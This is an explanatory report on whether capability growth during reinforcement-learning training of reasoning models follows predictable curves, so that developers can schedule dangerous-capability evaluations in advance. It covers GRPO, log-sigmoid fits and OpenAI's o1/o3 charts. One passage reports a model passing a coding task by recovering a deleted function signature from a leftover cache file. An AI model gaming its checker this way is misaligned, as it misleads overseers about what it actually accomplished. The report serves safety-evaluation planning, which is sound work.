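# Can Capability Gains During Reinforcement Learning Be Predicted Well Enough to Schedule Safety Evaluations in Advance?

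## Reinforcement learning for reasoning and the need to choose test points in advance

Reinforcement learning (RL) trains a computer program by trial, error and reward. Since late 2024, developers of large language models have used it to build reasoning models, which write out long working before they answer and do far better than older models at mathematics, programming and science. The developer first pretrains a network on a very large body of text to predict the next token (a word or a piece of one), then usually fine-tunes it on examples of good answers, and only then starts RL. Much of the model's skill at hard problems comes from this last stage.

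Some of those skills, such as finding and exploiting software flaws, can do harm. Developers test for harmful skills and want to detect them before the model has fully acquired them. But the tests take time and the model keeps changing during training, so developers have to decide in advance when to pause the run and test. How well they can choose those points depends on how predictably skills grow during RL.

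### The training loop

*DeepSeek-R1* (2025), from the Chinese AI company DeepSeek, describes one such run in unusual detail. The model, DeepSeek-R1-Zero, started from the pretrained DeepSeek-V3-Base and skipped the fine-tuning stage, so its gains over V3-Base came from RL alone. The run repeated a short loop 10,400 times.

In each step the model wrote 16 answers to each of 32 questions. The answers to a question differed because the model picks each token at random, according to the probabilities it computes. A checker then marked each answer. One of DeepSeek's examples is a competition-style problem about a sum of square roots, and its answer is 12. The model has to put its final answer in a box, and a simple program compares the contents of the box with 12. For programming problems, the checker runs the submitted code against a set of tests. DeepSeek also rewarded answers for keeping to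 a fixed layout, but no part of the reward depended on whether the reasoning was sound.

The marks then change the model's weights, the numbers inside the network that determine its output. DeepSeek's method, Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), compares each answer with the others to the same question:

advantage = (reward of this answer − mean reward of the group) / standard deviation of the group

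Suppose that 4 of the 16 answers give the correct result, 12, and the rest are wrong, and that the only reward is 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one. The mean reward is 0.25 and the standard deviation is about 0.43, so each correct answer has an advantage of about +1.73 and each wrong one about −0.58. The update makes the tokens of the correct answers more likely and those of the wrong answers less likely. A clipping rule and a penalty keep the updates small. The clipping rule limits how much the training objective can gain from any one change in probability, and the penalty grows as the model moves away from a reference copy of itself, which DeepSeek replaced every 400 steps.

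If all 16 answers are wrong, or all 16 are right, they receive the same reward and the model learns nothing from the question in that step. This kind of RL therefore needs some successes to learn from. Dwarkesh Patel, in *The sample efficiency black hole*, describes it as using computation against a verifier to find good data, and points out that the model must already have some chance of reaching the correct solution.

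### Measuring progress during a run

A developer who repeats DeepSeek's run and wants to follow the model's progress would first record RL compute, the computation used so far in the RL stage, separately from pretraining compute. DeepSeek used 512 Nvidia H800 chips for about 198 hours, or roughly 101,000 GPU-hours. Others count in FLOP, the number of arithmetic operations. Converting between the two requires an assumption about what fraction of their rated speed the chips reach. The research institute Epoch AI assumed 30% when it converted the RL stage of an Nvidia model, and warned that the true rate for RL could differ.

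The developer saves copies of the weights, called checkpoints, at chosen moments. An evaluation checkpoint is one on which the developer runs capability tests.

The score on the training problems is a poor guide to progress because the model may see the same problem several times in a run, and the developer may change the problems along the way. Cursor, which makes an AI code editor, reports in *Introducing Composer 2.5* that its model came to solve most of its training tasks, so the company selected and created harder ones throughout the run. In such a run, a training score could stay flat while the model improved a great deal. Developers therefore keep a held-out validation set of problems from the same source that the model never trains on. Khatri, Madaan and colleagues (2025), in *The Art of Scaling Reinforcement Learning Compute for LLMs*, set aside 1,000 problems at random from about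 53,000 and tested the model on them every 100 training steps, with 16 answers to each problem.

The developer in the example does the same and so collects 16,000 answers at each checkpoint. If 4,800 are correct, the pass rate (the share of sampled answers that are correct, which DeepSeek's paper calls pass@1) is 30%. Sampling many answers also makes the measurement more stable. When DeepSeek instead had its models always choose the most likely token, scores varied considerably between checkpoints. For the AIME, an American high-school mathematics competition, DeepSeek settled on 64 answers per problem. R1-Zero's pass rate on the 2024 AIME rose from 15.6% at the start of RL to 77.9%.

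Pass@N is the share of problems that the model solves at least once in N attempts, and it can be far higher than the pass rate. A pass rate of 30% could mean that the model always solves 300 of the 1,000 problems and never solves the other 700, in which case Pass@16 is also 30%. It could also mean that the model has a 30% chance on every problem, in which case the chance of failing 16 times in a row is 0.7 to the power of 16, about 0.3%, and Pass@16 is 99.7%. The difference matters for safety because Pass@N better reflects what a person can achieve if they can try repeatedly and can tell when an attempt has worked. At a pass rate of 1% on a given task, 100 independent attempts produce at least one success 63% of the time.

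Both numbers include anything the checker accepts. In a task that required rebuilding a feature, Cursor found its model recovering a deleted function signature from a leftover cache file.

Suppose the model has to break into 1,000 software systems instead of solving mathematics problems. The developer sets the capability threshold at a 50% success rate, at which point it must strengthen its safeguards or halt training. The remaining choice is how far apart to space the tests. The interval multiple (k) is the factor by which compute grows from one evaluation checkpoint to the next. With k = 2 and a first test at 12,500 GPU-hours, the other tests fall at 25,000, 50,000 and 100,000 GPU-hours.

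### The logarithmic axis and the scale of RL compute

Charts of RL progress nearly always show compute on a logarithmic axis, where equal distances represent equal multiplications of compute rather than equal additions. The step from 100 to 1,000 GPU-hours is therefore as wide as the step from 10,000 to 100,000.

A logarithmic axis suits RL compute because an extra thousand GPU-hours matters much less late in a run than early. Going from 1,000 to 2,000 GPU-hours doubles the compute, while going from 99,000 to 100,000 adds about 1%. A logarithmic axis also keeps the early part of the curve visible. OpenAI published a chart of AIME scores for its reasoning models o1 and o3 against what Epoch AI takes to be RL compute. The earliest version of o1 on the chart used about a ten-thousandth of o3's compute and already scored around 25%. A linear axis long enough to include o3 would place that version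 almost at zero.

Points spaced equally on the chart are very unequally spaced in time, though. With 512 chips, R1-Zero went from 1,000 to 2,000 GPU-hours in about two hours, while the last doubling, from roughly 50,000 to 100,000, took about four days. A developer who tests at every doubling has almost no time between the early tests and much more between the late ones.

Khatri and colleagues estimate that R1-Zero's RL used only 3.75% as much compute as its pretraining. It comes to 3.6% of the 2.788 million GPU-hours that DeepSeek reported for the full training of V3, a figure quoted in *DeepResearchEval* (2026). Epoch AI had relayed a much higher estimate for R1-Zero's sister model, DeepSeek-R1, of about 20%, based on the assumption that RL generated some 2 trillion tokens. DeepSeek's own settings make that hard to believe. The R1-Zero run produced about 5.3 million answers, which would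 total roughly 0.2 trillion tokens even if every answer reached the maximum permitted length. R1's own RL used fewer GPU-hours than R1-Zero's, so the lower share is more credible.

Other early reasoning models used even less. Epoch AI estimated that the RL stage of Nvidia's Llama-Nemotron Ultra used under 1% of the compute spent pretraining its original base model, and that the figure for Microsoft's Phi-4-reasoning was under 0.01%. Both had first trained on worked solutions written by other reasoning models, so their small RL budgets are weak evidence of how much RL a frontier model needs.

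RL compute grew quickly from this low base. OpenAI reported that scaling RL for o3 raised training compute by another order of magnitude, and o3 came out four months after o1. Khatri and colleagues mention a similar jump between xAI's Grok-3 and Grok-4. In 2025 Epoch AI estimated that if RL compute kept growing tenfold every few months, it would reach the scale of the largest total training runs, perhaps within a year. Its growth would then have to slow to that of total training compute, about fourfold a year.

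At least one company has since reported using more compute for post-training (everything after pretraining, including RL) than for pretraining the base model. Cursor announced this in February 2026 in *Introducing Composer 1.5* (2026), along with 20 times more RL than its predecessor had on the same pretrained model. Cursor gave no absolute figures, and it is a special case because it started from an existing base model. In *Most AI Training Is Moving To Reinforcement Learning, Scale AI Says*, Kantrowitz (2026) quotes a manager at the data company Scale AI as saying that more than half of its training work involves RL, up from probably less than a quarter six months earlier. RL's share of one supplier's work may not match its share of compute.

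The evidence for the largest developers is indirect. SemiAnalysis holds that OpenAI built o1, o3 and the GPT-5 series on one base model, GPT-4o, and that all of its gains over 18 months came from post-training and RL. Zvi Mowshowitz, in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, uses OpenAI's own pretraining measurements to reach much the same view of the period from 2023 to late 2025, but adds that pretraining has been improving again since GPT-5.3. RL's share of compute at the frontier in 2026 is therefore uncertain. It was a few percent for R1-Zero and may be more than half elsewhere. A rule that counts only total training compute could miss a large RL scale-up on an unchanged base model.

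### Crossing a threshold between two tests

Mathematics answers are easy to mark compared with the results of most capability tests, but regular testing still adds many answers to a run. In their standard set-up, Khatri and colleagues trained on 768 answers a step, or 76,800 between tests, and each test took another 16,000, about a fifth as many again. A full test for a dangerous capability takes far longer. Testers give the model tools and long tasks, repeat each task because results vary, and work on elicitation, which means using prompts, tools or further fine-tuning to make the model show its full ability. In some fields, human experts have to judge the results. If such a round took two weeks, a run like R1-Zero's, which lasted just over eight days, would end before the testers had finished with the first checkpoint.

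Developers therefore run full tests at intervals, which some developers and regulators have set in written rules. The risk is that a model passes a test, continues training, and crosses the capability threshold well before the next test. A developer can pause training while it tests or repairs its safeguards. PYMNTS's *OpenAI Slams the Brakes as Meta Floors the Gas* reports that OpenAI stopped RL training for two weeks on models intended for deployment while it hardened its research environments and extended its monitoring. But pauses take time, and a developer that paused for a full test after every few steps would do very little training.

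The developer also cannot map the whole curve beforehand by running the training at many different scales. *Understanding Reasoning from Pretraining to Post-Training* (2026), a study of small chess-playing models, calls such sweeps prohibitively expensive for language models at frontier scale. The study found that, with a fixed compute budget, chess performance after pretraining gave useful information about performance after RL. It is doubtful how much a measurement at the end of pretraining could reveal about dangerous skills in large models after RL. Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, proposes in OpenAI's *Perplexity and Intelligence* that developers track perplexity, a measure of how badly a model predicts the next token, and agree on limits based partly on it. He also writes that nobody could tell in advance which capabilities would appear at which score. According to Mint's *Explained*,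 he acknowledges that step-by-step reasoning drastically raises capability without changing perplexity. The developer therefore still needs to run tests during RL.

How far apart those tests can safely be depends on the shape of the curve between them, and here two patterns are possible.

In the smooth pattern, the pass rate climbs steadily along the logarithmic axis, perhaps on an S-shaped curve that the developer can fit to the early checkpoints. Suppose the break-in model scores 20% at 12,500 GPU-hours and 30% at 25,000. A developer who trusts the trend expects 40% at 50,000 and the threshold of 50% at 100,000, and can book testers and prepare safeguards for those dates. The developer can also act at a lower score, called an action threshold, so that the model does not cross the real threshold unnoticed. If the score rises 10 points per doubling of compute, an action threshold of 40% leaves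 one doubling before the model reaches 50%.

In the abrupt pattern, the pass rate stays near zero for most of the run and then rises to a high level within a small part of it. Some reports of "aha moments", in which a model seems to suddenly pick up a new way of reasoning, suggest this pattern. Suppose the same model scores 1% at 25,000 and 50,000 GPU-hours, then rises from 1% to 60% between 55,000 and 60,000. The next test is at 100,000, so the model trains for more than 40,000 GPU-hours, or over three days on 512 chips, with a dangerous skill that nobody has detected. An action threshold of 40%, or even 10%, gives no protection, because the last score before the jump is below both. The developer would have to test every few thousand GPU-hours, put the stronger safeguards in place before the skill appears, or find another signal that changes before the pass rate does.

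## The S-shaped curve fitted to a single training run

The strongest evidence for the smooth pattern comes from Khatri and colleagues, whose study used more than 400,000 GPU-hours and earned an oral presentation at ICLR 2026, a leading machine-learning conference. They wanted to compare RL recipes without running each one to the end. A recipe is the full set of choices behind a run, such as the number of answers per step, the update rule and the number format. They looked for a formula that they could fit to the early part of a run and extend to the rest. Although the study was not about safety testing, a developer who wants to know when a pass rate will reach a threshold needs the same kind of formula.

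### The formula, worked by hand

They describe the pass rate on the held-out validation set with a log-sigmoid curve, which is S-shaped when compute is on a logarithmic axis:

R(C) = R0 + (A − R0) / (1 + (Cmid/C)^B)

C is the RL compute spent so far, and R(C) is the pass rate at that point. R0 is the pass rate at the start of RL, and A is the asymptote, which the curve approaches but never reaches. Cmid is the compute at which the pass rate is halfway between R0 and A. The exponent B sets how concentrated the gain is around Cmid.

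For a model that starts at a pass rate of 20% and has a ceiling of 60%, with Cmid = 10,000 GPU-hours and B = 2, Cmid/C is 2 at 5,000 GPU-hours. Its square is 4, so the denominator is 1 + 4 = 5. The gain is a fifth of the possible 40 points, or 8 points, which gives a pass rate of 28%. The other rows are calculated the same way.

| RL compute (GPU-hours) | (Cmid/C)^B | Pass rate |
|---|---|---|
| 2,500 | 16 | 22.4% |
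| 5,000 | 4 | 28.0% |
| 10,000 | 1 | 40.0% |
| 20,000 | 0.25 | 52.0% |
| 40,000 | 0.0625 | 57.6% |
| 80,000 | 0.0156 | 59.4% |

The model gains 12 points in each of the two doublings around the midpoint but fewer than 2 in the last doubling, even though that one uses 40,000 GPU-hours.

The formula is easier to reason about when rearranged:

(R − R0) / (A − R) = (C/Cmid)^B

The left side is the gain already made divided by the gain still to come. Each doubling of compute multiplies it by 2^B, which is 4 in the example, so the ratio is 0.25 at 5,000 GPU-hours, 1 at 10,000 and 4 at 20,000. The model therefore goes from 20% to 80% of its total gain in two doublings when B = 2 and in four when B = 1. When Khatri and colleagues trained a model on mathematics and programming in a single run, the fitted B was 2.05 for mathematics and 1.09 for programming, so the programming score took nearly twice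 as many doublings to cover the same share of its total gain. *How RL Reshapes LLM Reasoning* (2026) points out that B alone does not determine the slope, because the number of points gained per doubling also depends on the gap between R0 and A and on the model's position along the curve.

### How the runs and the fits were made

Most of the runs used a model with 8 billion parameters. Khatri and colleagues first fine-tuned it on a filtered set of worked solutions, then trained it by RL on mathematics problems, with a reward of +1 for a correct answer and −1 for a wrong one. Each answer could use up to 12,000 tokens for working and 2,000 for the solution. In the standard set-up, 64 Nvidia GB200 chips generated answers while another 16 updated the weights.

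The team tested individual design choices in runs of 3,500 to 4,000 GPU-hours and combined the best options into a recipe called ScaleRL. It then undid one choice at a time in runs of 16,000 GPU-hours to check that each still helped. The largest runs took 30,000 to 100,000 GPU-hours.

The team fitted each curve to the validation scores described earlier, measured about every 150 GPU-hours at this scale, and discarded roughly the first 1,500 GPU-hours. Fitting A, B and Cmid together was difficult, so they tried every ceiling A from 45% to 80% in steps of half a percentage point, together with 100 values of Cmid between 100 and 40,000, and found the best B for each pair. They kept the combination with the smallest sum of squared errors.

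The search cannot return a ceiling above 80%, whatever the data. This caused no problem here, since the highest fitted ceiling among the large runs was 71%, but a team using the method for safety tests would have to widen the search range to track a skill that might reach 95%.

### The forecasts and the size of their errors

The team fitted the curve to the first part of a run, extended it to forecast later scores, and then continued training to check the forecast. They did this at three scales. The largest model was Meta's Llama-4 Scout, a mixture-of-experts model that uses only some of its parts for each token, so about 17 billion parameters are active at a time. At all three scales, the later scores were close to the extended curve.

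The last two columns below show the share of the total climb from R0 to A that the model had completed when the fit stopped and at the end of the forecast. Both are calculated from the formula using the published values of B and Cmid.

| Run | Fitted up to (GPU-hours) | Forecast for (GPU-hours) | A | B | Cmid | Climb done at end of fit | Climb done at end of forecast |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
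| 8B model, batch size 768 | 8,000 | 16,000 | 61.0% | 1.92 | 2,542 | 90% | 97% |
| 8B model, batch size 2,048 | 50,000 | 100,000 | 64.5% | 1.70 | 10,909 | 93% | 98% |
| Llama-4 Scout | 16,000 | 45,000 | 71.0% | 1.65 | 4,242 | 90% | 98% |

Every forecast began when the model had already made about nine-tenths of its gain. Even if the models had started from zero, the curves left at most about 4, 3 and 6 points still to come, so a developer who guessed that the scores would stop rising would have been wrong by no more than that. The forecasts therefore show that a run of this kind levels off at the ceiling the curve predicts and stays there for at least another doubling of compute. This helps a developer tell when a score has finished rising. The forecasts are much weaker evidence that a curve fitted halfway up the slope could predict when the model will reach a given score.

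The appendices report several fits to the 100,000 GPU-hour run. Fitting the data between 1,500 and 50,000 GPU-hours gave a ceiling of A = 64.5% and B = 1.70. Starting the fit from zero gave the same values, and starting it from 5,000 changed only B, to 1.67. Fitting the whole run gave A = 65.5% and B = 1.56, so including the second half raised the estimated ceiling by one percentage point.

Three repeated runs of ScaleRL gave ceilings that varied by at most 1.5 points either way, and the team used 2 points as its margin of error. They gave no margin for B because it depends on the fitted value of A and was hard to estimate. This omission matters more for scheduling tests than for comparing recipes, because B and Cmid determine when the model reaches each score on the way to its ceiling.

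An error of two points in the fitted ceiling causes a small error in timing when the capability threshold is well below the ceiling, but it can cause a very large one when the threshold is just under it, which is the worst case for this method. In the worked example, suppose the true ceiling could be anywhere from 58% to 62% and everything else is known. The model reaches a pass rate of 40% somewhere between 9,500 and 10,500 GPU-hours, which is precise enough for scheduling tests. It reaches 58% at about 31,000 GPU-hours if the ceiling is 62%, at about 44,000 if the ceiling is 60%, and never if the ceiling is 58%.

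In *Scaling Self-Play with Self-Guidance* (2026), another group used the same formula for a model that proves theorems and found a similarly stable asymptote, which varied by 1.1% when they randomly dropped half of the data points. Their score was the share of theorems the model had solved at least once so far, which can only go up, so it should be smoother than a pass rate. They note that nobody can observe the true asymptote, and they treat the fitted one as a supplement to long runs.

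### Why a sigmoid and not a power law

Researchers usually describe pretraining with a power law. For a pass rate, this would be R(C) = A − D/C^B, where D is a constant. Each doubling of compute C would shrink the distance to the ceiling A by the same factor. Khatri and colleagues tried this form but preferred the sigmoid for three reasons.

A pass rate has a floor as well as a ceiling, but the power law has only a ceiling. The sigmoid and the power law nearly agree at high compute, because 1/(1 + x) is close to 1 − x when x is small. With x = (Cmid/C)^B, this approximation turns the sigmoid into a power law with D = (A − R0) × Cmid^B. In the worked example, the power law gives 57.5% at 40,000 GPU-hours and the sigmoid gives 57.6%. At 5,000 GPU-hours, the power law gives −100%.

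Researchers avoid such nonsensical results by fitting power laws only above some minimum compute. RL runs have few data points to spare, and the fit to the largest run used only about 75 tests.

The third reason is the most important. On the 100,000 GPU-hour run, a power law fitted between 1,500 and 50,000 GPU-hours predicted a ceiling of 100%, while the real curve flattened near 65%. Fitted between 5,000 and 50,000, it predicted 74%. The fit gave the right ceiling only when the team restricted it to high compute, for example 30,000 to 60,000 GPU-hours, when there is little left to forecast. A developer relying on the power law would have prepared for capabilities that the run did not reach.

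*Understanding Reasoning from Pretraining to Post-Training* identifies a weakness of the sigmoid, which is that its ceiling can't be estimated reliably until a run is long enough to start flattening. For example, a second imaginary model might also start at 20% with B = 2, but have a ceiling of 80% and a Cmid of about 12,250 GPU-hours. Both models score 22.4% at 2,500 GPU-hours, and at 5,000 the first scores 28.0% and the second 28.6%, yet they end up 20 points apart. With 16,000 answers per test, random variation in the answers alone has a standard deviation of about 0.35 points, so the 0.6-point gap barely stands out. Two dozen tests average out some of this noise, but training adds its own fluctuations.

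The chess study did not try to estimate a ceiling because most of its runs covered only the early part of the curve. It instead fitted a straight line against the logarithm of compute, the shape that frontier laboratories' published charts also suggest.

The sigmoid predicts well late in a run, but a developer who wants warning of a dangerous skill needs the forecast early, when curves that fit the data can predict quite different later gains.

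### Recipes that leave the curve

Khatri and colleagues claim predictability only for stable, scalable recipes, and many of the recipes they tested were neither. Their starting recipe broke down after about 3,500 GPU-hours. A higher clipping limit extended that to about 5,000, a more precise number format to about 6,000, and a different update rule, CISPO, to about 7,000. A recipe modelled on DeepSeek's GRPO became unstable after about 6,000 GPU-hours.

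Performance drops usually came from answers that ran past the length limit. As training went on, the model wrote longer working and more answers were cut off, leaving fewer for each update to learn from. Once 10% to 15% of answers were being cut off, performance typically fell and did not recover without intervention. In ScaleRL runs on the 8B model, the share stayed below 5% for more than nine-tenths of the run, and for Scout it stayed below 2% throughout. The team recommends monitoring the truncation rate as a warning sign, which is easy to do.

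Several runs with another update rule, GSPO, broke down with less warning. They diverged partway through, and the score dropped suddenly. Going back to an earlier checkpoint worked for the 8B model but not for Scout, and the team found no bug that would explain it.

Ding, Chen and colleagues (2025) found the same limit in *Rethinking Expert Trajectory Utilization in LLM Post-training for Mathematical Reasoning* when they applied the formula to RL after fine-tuning. The curve did not fit their unstable runs, so they used the highest score each run had reached instead of a fitted ceiling.

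Although a collapsing score is not dangerous in itself, it complicates scheduling because the developer then changes the recipe, and the new recipe can have a different ceiling.

Numerical precision is the clearest case. To save time, neural networks usually do much of their arithmetic in 16-bit formats. When Khatri and colleagues switched the model's output layer, which produces the token probabilities, to 32 bits, the fitted ceiling rose from 52% to 61%. Precision matters because the chips that generate the answers and the chips that update the weights run different software. The update compares the probabilities that the two assign to the same token, so small rounding differences affect the training signal. *Defeating the Training-Inference Mismatch via FP16* (2025) traces the mismatch mainly to BF16, the 16-bit format most common in training, and reports that FP16, which rounds more finely,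 virtually removes it. *Diagnosing Training Inference Mismatch in LLM Reinforcement Learning via a Zero-Mismatch Reference* (2026) uses a version of the training system with no mismatch and concludes that the mismatch alone can trigger a collapse.

Suppose the capability threshold is 55% and the curve fitted under the old number format levels off at 52%. The developer has no reason to expect a crossing. An engineer then fixes the rounding for reasons unrelated to safety, and the model's new curve passes 55% and levels off at 61%. Khatri and colleagues said in their ICLR talk that longer training cannot make up for a recipe's low ceiling. A low fitted ceiling should therefore reassure a safety team only while the recipe stays the same.

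It is also hard to know beforehand which changes matter. When the team removed the 32-bit fix from the finished ScaleRL recipe, the 8B model did about as well without it, while Scout did worse. Increasing the clipping limit in DAPO, a variant of GRPO, raised the ceiling up to an optimum and then lowered it, though one might have expected the limit to affect only the speed of learning. Changing the number of answers per problem between 8 and 32, with the total batch held fixed, left the curves much the same. Allowing answers of 32,000 tokens instead of 14,000 raised the ceiling from 61% to 64.5%, but it also moved the midpoint from about 2,500 to 11,300 GPU-hours, so the setting with the higher ceiling looked worse at first.

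The ceiling also depends on the model's earlier training. On six mathematics benchmarks, Ding and colleagues found that RL applied directly to a 7-billion-parameter base model had a fitted ceiling of 74.3 points. The same model fine-tuned on a large set of worked solutions, with no RL, scored 76.9, and RL then raised the score further. A is therefore the limit of one recipe applied to one starting model, and another round of training could take the model past it.

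### The discarded start and the tests outside the training set

Khatri and colleagues left out about the first 1,500 GPU-hours because the early scores, particularly in the less stable set-ups, often flattened too soon or deviated from the curve. The cut-off is a rule of thumb, equal to about one pass through the training problems. A smaller value added noise, and a larger one removed too many data points. The cut-off made little difference for the stable runs, as refits of the 100,000 GPU-hour run showed.

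The mean score rises fast and almost in a straight line over the first 1,500 GPU-hours. On the fitted curve for the standard ScaleRL run, the model has made about 27% of its total gain by then. Interconnects' *How to scale RL* (2025), a commentary on the study, describes a typical run as making around 80% of its gain in the first few steps. On 80 chips, 1,500 GPU-hours take less than a day. A developer cannot use the fitted curve to schedule tests in that period and would hardly have time to run a full one anyway. The sensible precaution is to test the model before RL begins and leave a wide margin below the threshold.

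Another problem is that the validation set closely resembles the training problems, whereas tests for dangerous capabilities do not. In runs with small batches, scores on outside benchmarks stopped improving early while the validation score kept climbing, so the fitted curve would have been right about validation but too optimistic about the outside benchmarks. The error may not always go in that direction, since a larger batch, longer answers and a larger model each improved the outside scores as well as the validation score. Entropy, a measure of how varied the model's choice of tokens is, did not help to tell the runs apart. It fell at almost the same rate per step with a batch size of 768 as with 2,048, though the larger batch did much better on outside benchmarks at every stage.

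The team tested one other domain, programming, by adding it to the mathematics run, and both scores stayed on their extended curves. Later studies have fitted the same formula to more benchmarks, with mixed results. Interconnects points out that the main experiments used a single set of mathematics problems, most of which an 8B model can learn to solve from worked solutions alone. It adds that the experiments offer no guidance on choosing a base model, and it regards the curves as mainly a tool for choosing between recipes. That fairly describes the study's aim. The study leaves open whether a skill that the model can barely exercise at the start of RL, such as breaking into a well-defended system, would follow the same curve.

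## Straight-line gains on a logarithmic axis at larger scale

Khatri and colleagues continued their largest runs until the score flattened. The charts that frontier developers have published end before that point, and on them the score rises roughly in a straight line against the logarithm of RL compute. On such a log-linear curve, multiplying compute by a given factor always adds the same number of points. If going from 100 to 1,000 GPU-hours adds 15 points, going from 10,000 to 100,000 also adds 15.

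### The o1 and o3 charts

When OpenAI launched o1, its first reasoning model, in September 2024, it published two charts of the model's AIME scores, one against training compute and the other against inference compute, which is the compute the finished model uses to answer a question. Both horizontal axes were logarithmic and had no numbers, though a later version added relative values. The chart of o1 and o3 described earlier comes from OpenAI's livestream for o3 in April 2025. Epoch AI notes that the presenters explained nothing beyond what was on the screen, so reading the axis as RL compute is an inference. It is a sound one, because the earliest version of o1 could hardly have scored as well as it did if the axis showed total compute.

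Toby Ord, in *How Well Does Reinforcement Learning Scale?* (2025), estimated the slopes of these lines. The last column below follows from his figures.

| Chart | Increase in compute | AIME score | Points per tenfold |
|---|---|---|---|
| o1, RL compute | 100 times | about 33% to 66% | 16.5 |
| o1 and o3, RL compute | 10,000 times | about 26% to 88% | 15.5 |
| Ord's rule of thumb for RL | 10,000 times | 20% to 80% | 15 |
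| o1, inference compute | 100 times | about 20% to 80% | 30 |

A gain of fifteen points per tenfold increase is about 4.5 points per doubling. The hypothetical break-in model from the first section gained 10 points per doubling, more than twice as fast. The two RL charts use different versions of the AIME but have nearly the same slope, which is somewhat reassuring. However, both come from one developer and cover one kind of mathematics problem, and Ord knows of no RL training curves from OpenAI for any other benchmark.

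The line has to bend eventually, because no score can pass 100%. Ord presumes that it is the middle of a larger S-curve. Forethought's *Inference Scaling & the Log-x Chart* (2025) describes the same effect in charts of repeated sampling, where scores look straight between about 20% and 80% and the S appears only over a wider range. Similarly, a straight line joining the points on a log-sigmoid curve where a model has made 20% and 80% of its total gain stays within 1.7% of that gain from the curve. That gap is too small to see on a chart with a handful of points, so scores that form a straight line in a launch presentation could still be close to their ceiling.

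### Why RL compute buys less than inference compute

Ord focused on the difference between the last two rows of the table. The inference line is twice as steep, so RL compute needs twice as many tenfold increases to produce the same improvement. A tenfold increase in RL compute therefore improves performance about as much as letting the model write three times as many tokens.

Ord checked this against other OpenAI charts that plot scores against the number of tokens used. o3, which had ten times the RL compute of o1, matched o1's scores with about a third of the tokens, as the rule predicts. GPT-5 had a similar advantage over o3 on SWE-bench, a test of fixing real software bugs, and on GPQA Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions. Ord points out that this would fit the rule if GPT-5 had ten times the RL compute of o3. GPT-5's RL compute hasn't been published, so the second comparison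 only illustrates the rule.

Ord connects the shallow slope to how little information RL provides, which he estimates at less than a ten-thousandth as much per FLOP as next-token prediction. But a constant difference in efficiency wouldn't change the slope. If RL always needed 10,000 times more compute than another method, its line would sit four tenfold steps further right on the chart and rise just as steeply. The line would be shallower only if RL became less efficient as training went on.

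Longer answers have exactly this effect. In the R1-Zero run, the average answer grew roughly in proportion to the number of steps, from around 500 tokens to around 9,000 over 8,000 steps. The checker still gave each answer one mark for correctness, so the model paid about 18 times as much compute for the same amount of feedback. When the cost of a step grows in proportion to the step number, total compute grows with the square of the number of steps:

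C ∝ s², so s ∝ √C

A hundred times the compute then gives only ten times as many steps. If the score rises by 30 points for every tenfold increase in steps, it rises by 15 for every tenfold increase in compute. This halving matches the gap Ord measured, but that proves little, because there is no reason to expect a tenfold increase in steps to raise the score exactly as much as a tenfold increase in inference tokens. The calculation also assumes that progress depends on the logarithm of the number of steps.

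If the explanation is right, the developer partly controls the slope. Once answers stop growing, because they have reached a length limit or because the developer penalises long ones, each step uses the same amount of compute and the line plotted against compute gets steeper. A safety team that had spaced its tests according to the old slope would then see the model improve up to twice as fast per doubling of compute as it had planned for.

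### One run or several

The o3 chart may mix progress within a run with differences between models. Within a run, only the compute grows. Between o1 and o3, OpenAI could also have changed the training problems, the update rule or the permitted length of answers. Ord describes the points as o1's training progress over three tenfold increases in compute, followed by o3's over a fourth, while Epoch AI refers to different versions of o1. OpenAI has not said whether the points are checkpoints from one run or the results of separate runs.

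The shape of the line on the o3 chart is weak evidence that it joins separate runs. On the log-sigmoid curve with B = 2, a model goes from 10% to 90% of its total gain while compute grows ninefold. With B = 1.09, the lowest value that Khatri and colleagues gave for their mixed run, this takes about a 56-fold increase. The o3 chart climbs steadily over a 10,000-fold increase. If OpenAI's runs followed curves like these, the line must join separate runs, each of which climbed faster than the line and levelled off higher than the one before. The evidence is weak because a single run can also produce a long, slow climb. Epoch AI reads the accuracy curve in DeepSeek's paper, which comes from one run, as roughly log-linear in training steps.

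The slope between generations is useful for guessing where the next model will end up, but it may be much too shallow for deciding when to stop and test during that model's training. A developer who took 4.5 points per doubling from the o3 chart might test once per doubling and expect a small change each time. The worked example in the previous section gained 12 points in each of the two doublings around its midpoint, nearly three times as much.

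Joining model generations on one chart can also hide what has improved. Forethought makes this point about another chart, which plots o1's and o3's ARC-AGI scores against the cost of answering, where OpenAI never tested the two models at the same cost. A new model may reach the same score with less compute, have a higher ceiling, or improve faster as compute increases, and these are hard to tell apart unless the two models' compute ranges overlap. The ranges don't overlap on the RL chart either, since o3's part of the line starts where o1's ends.

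### Developers' reports from 2026

Two developers have since published RL curves for models of their own, and both describe them as log-linear.

Meta's *Introducing Muse Spark* (2026), which announces the company's new reasoning model, reports that pass rate and Pass@16 on the training data both grew log-linearly with the number of RL steps. For a held-out set, Meta says only that accuracy improved smoothly and that the gains generalised predictably. This is weaker support for a log-linear forecast than it first appears, because scores on training problems can mislead for the reasons given earlier, and Meta does not state how much compute the steps used.

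If the length of answers grew as a fixed power of the number of steps, a line that was straight against steps on a logarithmic axis would also be straight against compute, only with a different slope. Muse Spark's training did not follow this pattern. Meta rewarded correct answers but penalised thinking time, and on the AIME and some other tests this caused what it calls a phase transition. The model first improved by thinking longer, then compressed its reasoning into far fewer tokens, and then lengthened it again while its performance improved further. Each step would have used less compute during the compression and more afterwards, so a straight line against steps would bend when redrawn against compute. Meta reports an abrupt change in the length of the reasoning but does not mention a sudden jump in the score.

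Microsoft AI's *MAI-Thinking-1* (2026) is a technical report on a mixture-of-experts model with about 35 billion active parameters, which learned to reason through RL with no earlier exposure to worked reasoning. The report shows scores during RL on the 2025 AIME, on a hard subset of the programming benchmark LiveCodeBench and, in a separate run focused on coding, on a version of SWE-bench. Microsoft reports optimising its RL system for log-linear gains lasting many thousands of steps. That is encouraging for predictable training, but it makes the published curves a selected sample, since a company can adjust its recipe until the gains are log-linear and then publish the result. To estimate how often the trend breaks, a safety team would also need results from the recipes that failed along the way.

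Microsoft also averaged each point on the AIME mathematics and LiveCodeBench curves over three neighbouring checkpoints. This reduces noise, but it would also spread a sudden jump over several points and make it look like a slope, so these curves are poor evidence that no jumps occurred.

Ord reports that leading companies often keep their training curves confidential. He argues that no rival is scaling notably better than OpenAI, because rivals' base and reasoning models are roughly as good as OpenAI's. That is a reasonable guess about the average slope, but it doesn't establish whether other companies' curves are as smooth.

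### Power laws in studies with published designs

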